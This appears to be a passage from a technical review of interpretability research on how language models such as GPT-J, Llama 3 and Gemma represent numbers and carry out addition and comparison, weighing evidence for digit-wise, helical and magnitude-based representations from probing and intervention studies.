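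Even a correct direction might not be enough for exact arithmetic, because a very good fit to a line can still be too coarse. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the numbers that the line accounts for. Take a line with $R^2 = 0.997$ over the whole numbers from 0 to 99. These numbers have a variance of about 833, of which the line misses 0.3%, so the typical error per number is

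$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.003 \times 833} \approx 1.6$$

Adding two numbers on this line adds their errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the typical error of the sum is $\sqrt{2} \times 1.6 \approx 2.2$. Rounding gives the right answer only when the error is below 0.5, which happens about 18% of the time.

Kantamneni and Tegmark did the equivalent calculation with a real model's states. They took GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 after its first layer, reduced them to the 50 directions in which they vary most, and fitted a line with an $R^2$ of 0.997. They then added the positions of two numbers along this line and counted the result as correct if it was closest to the position of the true answer. For sums below 100, this worked less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. By the same calculation as above, the line would need an $R^2$ of about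 0.9999 to match GPT-J.

This argument has a gap, because in a fixed prompt 36 is off the line by the same amount every time. The error is therefore systematic, and a network could learn to correct it. But the network would have to identify 36 by something other than its position on the line, so the exact part of the calculation would no longer depend on the line.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that linear probes recover three-digit answers poorly, while other kinds of probe recover them with high accuracy from deeper layers. The exact answer is in the model's state, though apparently not along a single straight line.

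On the mixed account, the line only has to give a magnitude within 5 of the sum. With a typical error of 2.2, it would do so about 97% of the time. So although the line gets four sums in five wrong on its own, it would be accurate enough as half of a mixed representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's calculation is therefore evidence only against a model using the line alone.

### Tasks that need only a rough value

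An imprecise scale is also good enough to compare most pairs of numbers. If we use the same line and the same errors to decide which of two different numbers from 0 to 99 is larger, we get about 99% of random pairs right, because most pairs are much further apart than the error. Comparison is therefore the natural place to look for a magnitude variable that a model uses. Several studies have intervened on comparisons, but most tested something other than the size of a number.

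In an early study, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues gave a price task to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model built on Meta's first LLaMA. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca got 85% right. Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models that each solve the task perfectly, then searched Alpaca for their variables with a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to use.

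Two of the causal models use yes-or-no variables, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. Suppose the base has a price of 1 dollar and limits of 2 and 6 dollars, and the source has a price of 9 dollars and limits of 3 and 8 dollars. Both answers are no. Transferring the source's "above the lower limit" variable should change the base's answer to yes, because the source's price is above its lower limit and the base's price is already below its upper limit. Swaps of this kind reached an IIA of 0.85 or more at the best locations, compared with about 0.50 for randomly chosen directions.

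The other two causal models use amounts of money, either the midpoint between the limits or the pair of limits itself. Their IIA peaked at around 0.72, against about 0.60 for random directions. The variables that worked were the results of comparisons, which carry one bit each, and the ones closest to a magnitude did worse. Alpaca may still have represented the amounts, since the limits come before the price in the prompt and Wu and colleagues searched only from the price onwards. The model may have finished using the amounts by then.

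Measurements with units make the task harder, because the larger numeral can belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the sign of a sum of two differences:

$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

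Here $r$ is the numeral and $s$ is the size of the unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with logarithms to base 10, the numerals contribute about +1.96 and the units contribute −2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

Sasaki and colleagues used DAS to look for these two differences as separate variables. In each test, they took the difference between numerals from one source prompt and the difference between units from another, then inserted both into a base prompt. If the first source contributes +2.2 and the second +1, the total is positive, and the model should name the base prompt's first quantity regardless of its original answer. In Qwen3-4B-Base, at the last token of the second unit, IIA was between 0.88 and 0.96 across four layers and three training runs, where chance is 0.5. They also tested the rival hypothesis that the model first converts each quantity to a common scale and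 then compares the two magnitudes. IIA for that hypothesis was above chance but consistently lower than for the two differences.

These scores are possible even if the model doesn't hold either difference precisely. Only the sign of the total matters, so a subspace with a crude version of each difference would pass most tests. Other results in the paper suggest that the differences are crude. For close comparisons, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger were enough to explain 76% of the variation in the model's preference, while the true margin between the quantities explained 2%. Sasaki and colleagues also caution that their methods don't uniquely identify the model's mechanism. Their main search used 1,024 directions, compared with at most 16 in Feucht and colleagues' work on addition, so the subspace could hold much more than the intended variables.

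### The direction for "greater than"

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026), Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues looked for the components that produce a model's answer when it compares two numbers. They gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which it gets right 99.8% of the time. Each pair of prompts contained the same two numbers in opposite orders, so one answer was yes and the other no. They patched each attention head's output at the last position and measured how much of the logit difference between the two runs this restored. For four-digit numbers, two heads in layer 24 had the highest scores, 0.37 and 0.20, and the next best head scored 0.07.

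The outputs of these two heads separate cleanly into yes and no cases along their main direction of variation. Adding a multiple of this direction to a head's output shifted the model's preference between yes and no roughly in proportion to the amount added, and often reversed the answer. This response was much more orderly than any Zhu and colleagues obtained with sums.

However, the direction represents whether the first number is larger, which is compatible with either account of how the model represents the numbers. A model could determine this by comparing two magnitudes or by comparing digits from the left. Bhardia and colleagues found that patching the first digit of each number had a measurable effect at every length they tested. Either method would produce this effect, because the first digit contributes most to the magnitude and also comes first in a digit-by-digit comparison.

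Bhardia and colleagues argue that the two heads create the verdict rather than pass on one formed earlier, because yes and no cases do not separate along the two main directions of the state entering layer 24. I find this less convincing, because a verdict could lie along a direction with less variation, which this check would miss. They found similar circuits in other Qwen models, but in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 the yes and no cases separated earlier and no small group of heads was clearly responsible.

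*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) contains the closest counterpart to Zhu and colleagues' edit, applied to comparison. Weber's law is the psychological finding that people notice a difference between two quantities when it is a large enough fraction of them. Most of the paper concerns distances between internal states, which fit a logarithmic scale better than a linear one in every model tested. As a causal test, Cacioli also trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of a number, shifted states along the probe's direction, and compared the effect with that of shifts along ten random directions.

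Cacioli's preregistered test failed. It used ordinary comparisons between numerals, and the two models scored 51.5% and 43.0% on its main measure, below the preset threshold of 75%. Cacioli attributes this to the models' near-perfect accuracy on these prompts, which left little room for a shift to change their answers. An exploratory follow-up used less direct comparisons, such as "three dozen" with "twenty-eight", on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 79% of the time. Shifting the state at layer 5 changed the probability of its choice by 0.028 on average, about four times the effect of a shift along a random direction.

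At layer 23, where the distances between states fitted a logarithmic scale best, the shift had only about 1.2 times the effect of a random one. (The effect is listed as 0.001 in the paper's table and 0.011 in its text, but the ratio is about the same in both.) So the shift did not have its largest effect at the layer with the best logarithmic fit. The direction itself is also uncertain, because Cacioli fitted the probe to only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many different directions are guaranteed to fit perfectly.

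The evidence that a magnitude direction controls behaviour is therefore weaker than the comparison scores suggest. Shifting a state along such a direction made Mistral's sums larger in up to 73% of cases and moved Llama's comparisons by about three percentage points, but both attempts to reach a chosen number failed. The stronger comparison results came from intervening on the verdict about which number is larger, or on rough differences. A variable that represents only whether the first number is larger has the same value for 4,950 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so even perfect control of it gives no way to change 95 into 94.

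## Changing one digit of an answer

If the digit-wise account is right, a well-targeted edit should change one digit of a two-digit number and leave the other alone, turning 95 into 94 or 45. Researchers have tried such edits in Llama 3 8B at several points in the calculation, from a number in the prompt to the finished answer.

### Flipping a digit circle

Levy and Geva's circular probes read digits, but they also supply directions for an edit. To train them, Levy and Geva gave the model a number on its own and recorded the state $h$ at the number's last token. For the digit $x_i$ in a given place, they then looked for the matrix $P$ that brings the states closest to the right points on the digit circle:

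$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_{x} \left\lVert P' h(x) - \text{circle}_{10}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

$P$ has two rows, so it picks out two directions in the state, and the angle of $Ph$ gives the digit. The probes were fitted to 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others.

The same kind of probe did much worse when Levy and Geva wrote the numbers in other bases, typically getting no more than 20% right, so the probes were not flexible enough to read just anything. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. That is weak evidence about rough magnitude, though, because neighbouring positions on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on a digit circle.

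A probe may be able to read a digit that plays no part in the model's answer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tested Gemma 2 2B on three-digit sums chosen so that the model got about half of them wrong. In late layers, circular probes read the hundreds digit of the *correct* answer more than 90% of the time, so they could often read that digit even when the model then wrote a different one.

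To check whether Llama 3 8B uses its digit circles, Levy and Geva rotated them by half a turn. They used the prompt "x + 0 =", as in their linear baseline, and at layer 3 they reversed the part of x's state that lies along the two probe directions. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should change the 7 to a 2, so the model should print 325. They did this once for each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

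| Digit flipped | Exactly right | Close | Close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

An answer is close if it misses the target by no more than one step of the flipped digit. For a tens flip with a target of 325, anything from 315 to 335 is close. The last column shows how often a random number from 0 to 999 would be close. A random number would match the target exactly 0.1% of the time in every row. The three "close" rates are similar, but the rate for units flips is the most impressive because half of them landed within 1 of the target, while a hundreds flip only has to land within 100.

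The edit was also much larger than a plain flip. Levy and Geva made the reversed part 19 times as long as the original. If $p$ is the part of the state along the probe directions, this gives

$$h' = h - p - 19p = h - 20p$$

whereas a plain flip would give $h - 2p$. They found the factor of 19 by searching for the largest one at which the model still answered with a number. Their reasoning was that the model may represent a number in several ways at once, and that exaggerating one of them would make later layers rely on it more.

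That would explain why the exact rates are so low, since a second, unflipped representation would keep moving the answer back toward its original value. The directions from which a digit is easiest to read may also overlap only partly with those that later layers use, as in the earlier example of a linear probe. If the overlap is weak, changing the answer would also take a large push. Levy and Geva mention a third explanation, that some information about x had moved to other positions before layer 3. This seems less likely, because Mamidanna and colleagues found that the model could still get most sums right without any exchange between positions in its early layers.

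The factor of 19 is also a problem, because the model never produces a state with such a long digit component. Each layer rescales its input, so exaggerating this component shrinks everything else in the state. Levy and Geva don't report the effect of an equally large flip along two random directions. Disruption alone probably wouldn't bring half of the units flips within 1 of the target, so the digit circles seem to affect the output. But the edit needs this large a factor and still gives the exact answer at most 15% of the time, so it doesn't show that the circles are the model's main representation of a number.

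The experiment also doesn't test addition, because the model only had to copy x. As explained earlier, a half turn of a digit circle has the same effect as a half turn of a base-10 wave.

### Swapping the neurons for one column

*Modular Arithmetic* instead edits the model where it does the addition. It targets MLP neurons, which are the individual values an MLP computes from its input and then combines into its output. It looks for separate groups of neurons, each group handling one column of the sum.

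The researchers ran 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers, none of which involved a carry, and sorted them by the pair of digits in one column. Sorted by units, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong to the same class, because both have 7 + 1 in that column. They then gave each neuron a *Fisher score* for that column:

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of sums in class $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that class, and $\mu$ is the mean activation over all sums. The score compares how much the activation varies between digit pairs with how much it varies among sums that share a pair. Neurons that score above a threshold form the group for that column.

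The thresholds are fairly lenient. A column's pair of digits explains a share $F/(1+F)$ of a neuron's total variation, so the units threshold of 0.6 admits neurons for which the units digits explain as little as 38%. The tens and hundreds thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9, correspond to 33% and 47%. The rest of a neuron's variation may depend on the other columns, and a swap transfers that too.

Suppose the base is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source is 261 + 512 = 773. The researchers replace the activations of the units group in the base run with those from the source run, at the last position and in about ten layers starting at layer 15 or 16. The model then outputs 573, which has the source's units digit and the base's other two digits.

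They repeated this with 200 pairs of sums for each setting. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model's answer changed to exactly the intended one. For addition, when base and source share their first number, the best threshold gave these rates:

| Group swapped | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 24% |
| Tens | 33% | 15% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 33.5% |

These edits are far more successful than Levy and Geva's, and they use only activations that the model produces, though not in that combination. They are also good evidence against the model representing a number as a single magnitude, because blending 578 with 773 would give a number between them, and the edited answer, 573, is below both.

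They are much weaker evidence against the mixed account. The last digits in the example, 8 and 3, differ by 5, so 573 and 583 are equally close to 578 and the mixed account favours neither. Most other pairs are no better, because large differences between the last digits are rare when base and source share one number and no column carries. If every permitted combination of digits is equally common, the difference is 6 or more in only 12% of pairs and exactly 5 in another 9%. A model that worked entirely as the mixed account describes would therefore give the digit-wise answer to at least 79% of perfect units swaps.

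The swaps also changed digits that they should have left alone. For each pair, the researchers tracked the eight answers that can be made by taking each digit from either the base or the source. Swapping the units group in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also raised the probability of the answer with the source's tens and units by 11 points. Swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the intended answer by 46 points and that of the answer with the source's hundreds and tens by 5.

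More probability went to answers outside the eight tracked. In the units swap, the base answer lost 79 percentage points and the other seven together gained 49, so about 30 points went to untracked answers. That figure was about 26 points for the tens swap and 25 for the hundreds swap. An answer ten away from the digit-wise prediction, the typical sign of the mixed account, would usually be untracked, as would a near miss in the units digit or an output that isn't a number.

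In Llama 3 70B, the units swap affected other digits less but more often failed to change the answer. The answer with both tens and units digits from the source gained less than 4 points, but the base answer lost only 37. Presumably much of what determines a digit in the larger model lies outside the chosen neurons.

In Llama 3 8B, the three groups together contain 60.3% of the MLP neurons in an average layer, or roughly 8,600 out of 14,336. They overlap little, which supports the idea of separate columns, but each swap is still a very large intervention. It is also unclear what the hundreds neurons represent. One of them responds to answers from 900 to 999, which the researchers interpret as detecting the digit 9. It could equally be detecting rough size, since the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer gives its size to within a hundred.

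### The same edit with fifty neurons

Much smaller groups are enough. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, first patched the later MLP neurons of Llama 3 8B one at a time and kept the 320 with the largest effect on sums. Setting these to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons made no difference. They then trained a linear classifier to predict a digit of the answer from the 320 activations, and used its weights to rank the neurons by importance for each value of that digit.

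To change 136 into 137, they set the top 50 neurons for answers ending in 6 to zero, and set the top 50 for answers ending in 7 to their average activation on such answers. Such edits worked in 81.4% of cases for the units digit and 68.1% for the tens, but only 39.0% for the hundreds, even with 100 neurons. Units edits worked less often in two other models, averaging 49% in Llama 3.2 3B and 42% in Llama 3 70B.

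The success rate varied with the pair of digits. Changing a final 0 into a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it into a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. Du and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a helix-like representation of numbers, and their full set of results fits a circle well, with 9 next to 0. Changes between neighbouring digits on this circle succeeded 96% of the time on average, against 62% for changes between opposite digits such as 1 and 6. Changing 9 into 0 worked 99.4% of the time, although these digits are as far apart as possible on a line from 0 to 9.

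That last edit could also settle the question for units digits. Starting from 139, the digit-wise account predicts 130 and the mixed account predicts 140. However, Du and colleagues describe success as a move to an answer with the intended digit, and they don't report how often the other digits stayed the same. The 99.4% is strong evidence for separate digits if it consists of answers like 130, but equally strong evidence against them if it consists of answers like 140.

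### When the model writes one digit at a time

Results from models with single-digit tokens need a different interpretation, because these models only have to choose the first digit at the equals sign. *Modular Arithmetic* includes one such model, Gemma 2 9B. Once the numbers have reached the last position, at layer 28, the hundreds group includes 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons, and it remains large to the final layer. A tens group appears in layers 28 to 31 and then mostly disappears, and there is no units group. Swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the source's hundreds digit by about 90 percentage points. The researchers call this test somewhat trivial because the swap replaces most of the neurons.

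Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Readout* that when a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, is about to write one digit of an answer, it has already computed the next. Using DAS, they found 22 directions that carry the answer to two-digit sums and subtractions at the last position of the prompt, in layer 43 of 48. They split these into 9 directions that affect the choice between the ten digit tokens and 13 that the output layer cannot read.

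They then filled the two parts from different runs. In one test, the readable part came from a run with the answer 52 and the hidden part from a run with the answer 57. The model wrote 5, the first digit of both answers, and then usually 7, giving 57 in 69% of cases. When the researchers supplied the first digit, the hidden part determined the second digit in 77.6% of cases. With 52 and 67 as the two answers, the model produced the hybrid 57 in 51.6% of cases, compared with 7.5% when they replaced only the readable part.

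The hidden part may hold more than a digit, although this looks like a clear case of digit-wise editing. Juan and colleagues argue that it holds the whole number, because its geometry lets them pick out the right number from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time. The model has already written the 5 by the time it uses the hidden part, so a stored 67 and a stored 7 could both lead to 57.

The result is also more consistent with the one for Gemma 2 9B than it first appears. In both models, the state at the equals sign contains some information about the answer's second digit (the tens in a three-digit sum, the units in a two-digit one) and almost nothing else. Testing whether Gemma 4 12B prepares more than one digit ahead would require longer answers.

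### Digit directions that depend on their neighbours

The most precise edits are those of Yan, who worked on Llama 3 8B at the last position from layer 17 on, where the answer no longer depends on any other position. Yan first computed a direction for each digit value by taking a difference of means. For a tens digit of 5 in answers whose hundreds digit is 4, this is the average state for answers in the 450s minus the average for the other answers in the 400s, scaled to unit length. Writing it as $\hat{u}_{4,5}$, the edit that should turn 423 into 453 is

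$$h' = h - \beta\,\hat{u}_{4,2} + \alpha\,\hat{u}_{4,5}$$

It removes some of the direction for a 2 and adds some of the direction for a 5. Yan chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a small set of examples and kept them fixed. In the main procedure, Yan tried steps of half or all of the measured difference between the averages, so the edited states stay far closer to natural ones than Levy and Geva's do. An edit counts as a success only if the model prints exactly 453.

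These edits work when Yan learns and applies a direction under the same neighbouring digit, but the success rate drops sharply when the neighbouring digit differs. For example, the direction that makes the tens digit a 5 in the 700s doesn't reliably do so in the 400s, and directions for the units digit have the same problem when the tens digit changes. Yan reports the success rates only as curves, but gives numbers for the similarity between directions, measured by cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). For directions that set the same units digit under different tens digits, the average cosine falls from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. For the same tens digit under different hundreds digits, it falls from 0.87 to 0.68.

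This is a serious problem for the strictest form of the digit-wise account. If the state were the sum of a tens part and a hundreds part, each with fixed directions, the 450s would differ from the other 400s in the same way that the 750s differ from the other 700s, and any direction for a tens digit of 5 would work whatever the hundreds digit. The model doesn't store digits this way, at least in late layers.

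The decline with depth suggests a milder interpretation, in which the digits could be close to independent when the model finishes adding and merge into whole numbers afterwards. At layer 17 the directions are still nearly the same under every neighbour. They diverge as the state approaches the output, where the model has to choose one token from among 453, 753 and all the others. Those tokens have separate output scores, and the model need not raise them along the same directions.

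Part of the dependence in the units column may also come from how Yan measured it. The cosines describe the sum of the two units digits, from 0 to 18, with the tens sorted before any carry. A units sum of 13, unlike a sum of 3, also changes the tens digit of the answer, so even a model with perfectly separate digits would show some dependence on the tens.

Yan found that the directions change in an orderly way. For each pair of neighbouring digits, Yan fitted the rotation that best maps the whole set of directions learned under one neighbour onto the set learned under the other. After this rotation, the average cosines are 0.99 or higher, and edits with the rotated directions succeed nearly as often as direct ones. Neither a random rotation nor one fitted for the wrong neighbour restores the edits' success.

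The repair is less surprising than it seems from these controls. Yan fits the rotation to the same directions that a direct edit would use, those learned under the new neighbour. With a cosine of 0.99, the rotated direction is practically the same vector, so it is almost certain to work where the direct edit does. The good fit does show that the digit values are arranged in nearly the same way relative to one another under each neighbour. But even this would follow if the values were equally spaced, because a rotation can always map one set of ten equally spaced directions onto another. Fitting the rotation on eight digits and using it to edit the other two would be a real test, but Yan doesn't describe one.

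Juan and colleagues came closer to such a test, though the context they changed was the format of the sums, between text and images. They fitted a rotation between the directions Gemma 4 12B uses for sums in each format, then tested it on sums left out of the fit. Reusing the directions unchanged gave 53% of the effect of directions learned for the new format, while rotating and rescaling them gave 91%. So a model can arrange numbers the same way in both formats but along different directions, although this experiment changed whole answers rather than single digits.

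Even Yan's successful edits do not rule out the mixed account. A direction learned under one tens digit contains everything that differs, on average, between answers such as 428 and 421, including both the last digit and the difference of 7 in size. The edit from 421 to 428 would therefore also succeed if the mixed account were correct, because it shifts the rough magnitude together with the last digit.

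The failed transfers may be more revealing. On a wave of period 100, the step from 23 to 28 points exactly opposite to the step from 73 to 78. A direction for the final 8 learned in the twenties would therefore still set the last digit correctly in the seventies, but it would shift the magnitude the wrong way. Applied to 471, it should produce 468 instead of 478. Yan reports that transferred edits fail more often as the change in the digit grows, as this explanation predicts, but a wrong direction would also do more damage when the change is larger. Counting how many failures end in the intended digit and are exactly ten away from the intended answer would distinguish the two explanations.

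## Replacing a number with a helix or base-10 waves

The edits described so far add something to a state or swap part of it. A stricter test replaces the whole state with one calculated from a formula. If a model represents 36 as a line plus a few base-10 waves, an experimenter can calculate that combination, insert it in place of the real state, and still get the right sum. The replacement removes everything the formula leaves out, so a correct sum shows that the later layers didn't need what was removed.

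### Building a state from a formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran this test, mainly on GPT-J, with sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They assume that the state at a number's token, just before layer $l$, is

$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^T$$

Here $B(a)$ is the helix formula given earlier, which lists $a$ itself and then a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each of the nine columns of $C$ is a direction in the residual stream, and $B(a)$ gives the distance to move along each one. Only eight of the columns affect the result, because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number. The same $C$ must be used for all hundred numbers.

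To find $C$ for a given layer, they collect the model's states at the token for $a$ and use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each state to 100 coordinates along the directions in which the states vary most. They then use linear regression to find the coefficients that best predict those coordinates from $B(a)$, and reverse the PCA step to convert the coefficients into directions in the full residual stream.

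Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. When they broke GPT-J's number states down by frequency, they found sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Many longer periods were also strong, and of these they chose 100 because its component was large and because people write numbers in base 10.

For the test itself, suppose the source is "36+59=" and the base is "12+59=". They run the base, overwrite the state at the 12 with the calculated state for 36, and record how far the logit of 95 rises above its value in the unaltered base run. They call this a logit difference, but it follows only one answer, unlike the usual score that compares two. They averaged it over 100 pairs of prompts that GPT-J answers correctly. At the best layer for each kind of replacement, the results were:

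| State inserted | Rise in logit | Share of the real state's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real state | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles only, without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine PCA components of the real state | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

The PCA row is a strong baseline because it comes from the real state and keeps as much of the variation as nine directions can. The helix does better, so it must capture what the later layers use and not just what varies most.

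The polynomial row is the most useful for deciding between digits and magnitude. The polynomial uses the terms $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$, which can describe a straight number line or one that bends a few times, but can't follow a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Its score therefore roughly estimates how much of the effect a smooth magnitude scale can recover in GPT-J. Zhu and colleagues suggested that their edits to Mistral failed because the states for different numbers lie on a curved surface. In GPT-J, at least, allowing for a smooth curve recovers little more than a third of the effect, and most of the rest requires the short waves.

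The helix also beat PCA when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in its states for the other 20%. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the inserted state had no useful effect, so nine flexible functions can't fit any arbitrary set of states. Removing the helix directions from the real state hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the whole state.

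### Dropping the line keeps the magnitude

The circles score 6.83 without the line and 7.21 with it. But the circles also contain magnitude, since the period-100 circle orders the numbers from 0 to 99 as a line does, except that 99 is next to 0. These scores therefore don't show that magnitude hardly matters for addition.

The line and this circle also overlap, since the period-100 sine has a correlation of about −0.78 with the number itself over the numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the columns of $C$ were mostly at right angles to each other, with the line and the period-100 sine as the notable exception. Dropping the line therefore mostly removes information that the sine already carries. The circles can't distinguish a number from that number plus 100, because 100 is a multiple of all four periods.

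A test of whether magnitude matters would have to drop both the line and the period-100 circle. The remaining periods, 2, 5 and 10, determine only the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark's search for the best periods hints at what such a test would find. In Pythia-6.9B, the best helix with one circle used period 100, and the best helix with two circles used periods 10 and 100, which are the two waves that the mixed account needs.

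To check whether the period-100 component is smooth, they also fitted a period-100 helix to the numbers that don't end in 3 and looked at where 3, 13 and so on up to 93 fell. Each was roughly in its expected place, with 93 between 89 and 95. If the model had only a circle for the tens digit, 93 and 95 would share a point. This is mild evidence that, at the very start of GPT-J, the component is a smooth wave rather than a digit circle.

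### Where the helix loses to PCA

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the replacement on five other tasks. On $a - 23$ the helix again came close to the real state (7.05 against 7.45). The other four were less clear:

| Task | Real state | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |
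| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |

The helix performs worse than PCA on the first three rows, so GPT-J's number states probably contain something useful that the helix does not capture. The helix and polynomial tie on division by 5, which makes sense because most numbers give the same result as their neighbours when divided by 5 and rounded down. A smooth scale is therefore nearly enough, and the short waves add little.

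In the last row, the polynomial scores 0.88, close to the real state's 0.98, even though the inserted state contains almost no information about parity. A nine-term polynomial can't alternate between odd and even all the way from 0 to 99. Some of the 0.88 could come from erasing the base number's parity, and some from raising the logits of "0" and "1" together, which this score would count as a success. The scores for addition may be inflated in the same way. They are good for ranking the replacements, but they don't measure the share of sums that GPT-J would still get exactly right.

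### The Clock algorithm

If numbers are on circles, a model can add them by adding their angles, like hours on a clock. For 36 + 59, the angles on the period-10 circle are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180, the position of 5. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. The model doesn't have to carry the ten from 6 + 9, because that ten is a full turn on the period-10 circle and is already included in the sum on the period-100 circle.

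Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds using the "Clock" algorithm, an idea they take from earlier work on small transformers that do modular addition. In their account, GPT-J first represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a + b$, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

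The evidence for this order is fairly good. At some layers, the nine-term helix for $a + b$ describes the state at the last position better than 27 PCA components do. Its fit to the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 also improves with each layer, and these MLPs affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the MLPs act more directly on the logits.

The neuron results are more important for exactness, because Kantamneni and Tegmark scored them by accuracy. Keeping about 1% of GPT-J's neurons, and fixing all the others at their averages, was enough to complete 80% of the prompts. They then replaced the input to each remaining neuron with a formula:

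$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{Tt} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{Tt})\right)\right]$$

The constants $c$ and $d$ are fitted separately for each neuron. With these calculated inputs, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. So lines and waves together carry much of the information GPT-J needs to give exact answers.

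But the formula takes the correct value of $a + b$ as an input, so it can't explain how the model finds it. This is the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. They suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the angles for the two numbers, but they didn't find this calculation in the model. Without it, the case for the Clock is mostly a case for the representation. A model that looked up every sum in a table would also have helices for $a$ and $b$ before the lookup and a helix for $a + b$ after it, provided that it represents all numbers as helices. Small transformers can also add on circles by other routes, and Kantamneni and Tegmark cite one called "Pizza".

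The results are weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for $a + b$ fits the last position less well. In a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark say that models probably combine several algorithms, and suggest that Llama's MLPs, which have a different design, favour other algorithms. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two separate readings of its input. This explanation is slightly odd, because the identity above needs such a multiplication, and one might expect gating to make the Clock easier.

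GPT-J's mistakes fit the wave picture. Of the wrong numbers it gives for sums, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the answers that were 10 too low came from forgotten carries. If so, they should be more common when the units digits add up to more than 9, but there was no significant difference. They say this falsifies the carry explanation, which is a bit strong for a test that only failed to find an effect. The result is still what the mixed account predicts, and the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the last stage, where the helix becomes logits. GPT-J's logits over possible answers typically rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right one also get higher logits.

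### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked at the same kind of neurons and concluded that there is no single algorithm. The researchers studied four models, including GPT-J, but mainly Llama 3 8B. They located the relevant layers by patching, then kept about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) and fixed the other neurons in the middle and late MLPs at their averages. The model could still do arithmetic.

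They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of inputs, and many of the plots showed a simple rule. In "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the inputs or the result follow some other simple pattern. Each neuron slightly raises the logit of the right answer, and these increases add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

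To test it, they wrote a program that assigns a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activate the neuron overlap enough with the prompts that the rule covers. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Removing neurons from several rules that match a particular prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from unrelated rules. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that removing arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

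The account explains mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might fail on a prompt because too few rules cover it, but the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average. The total push towards the right answer was only slightly lower on those prompts.

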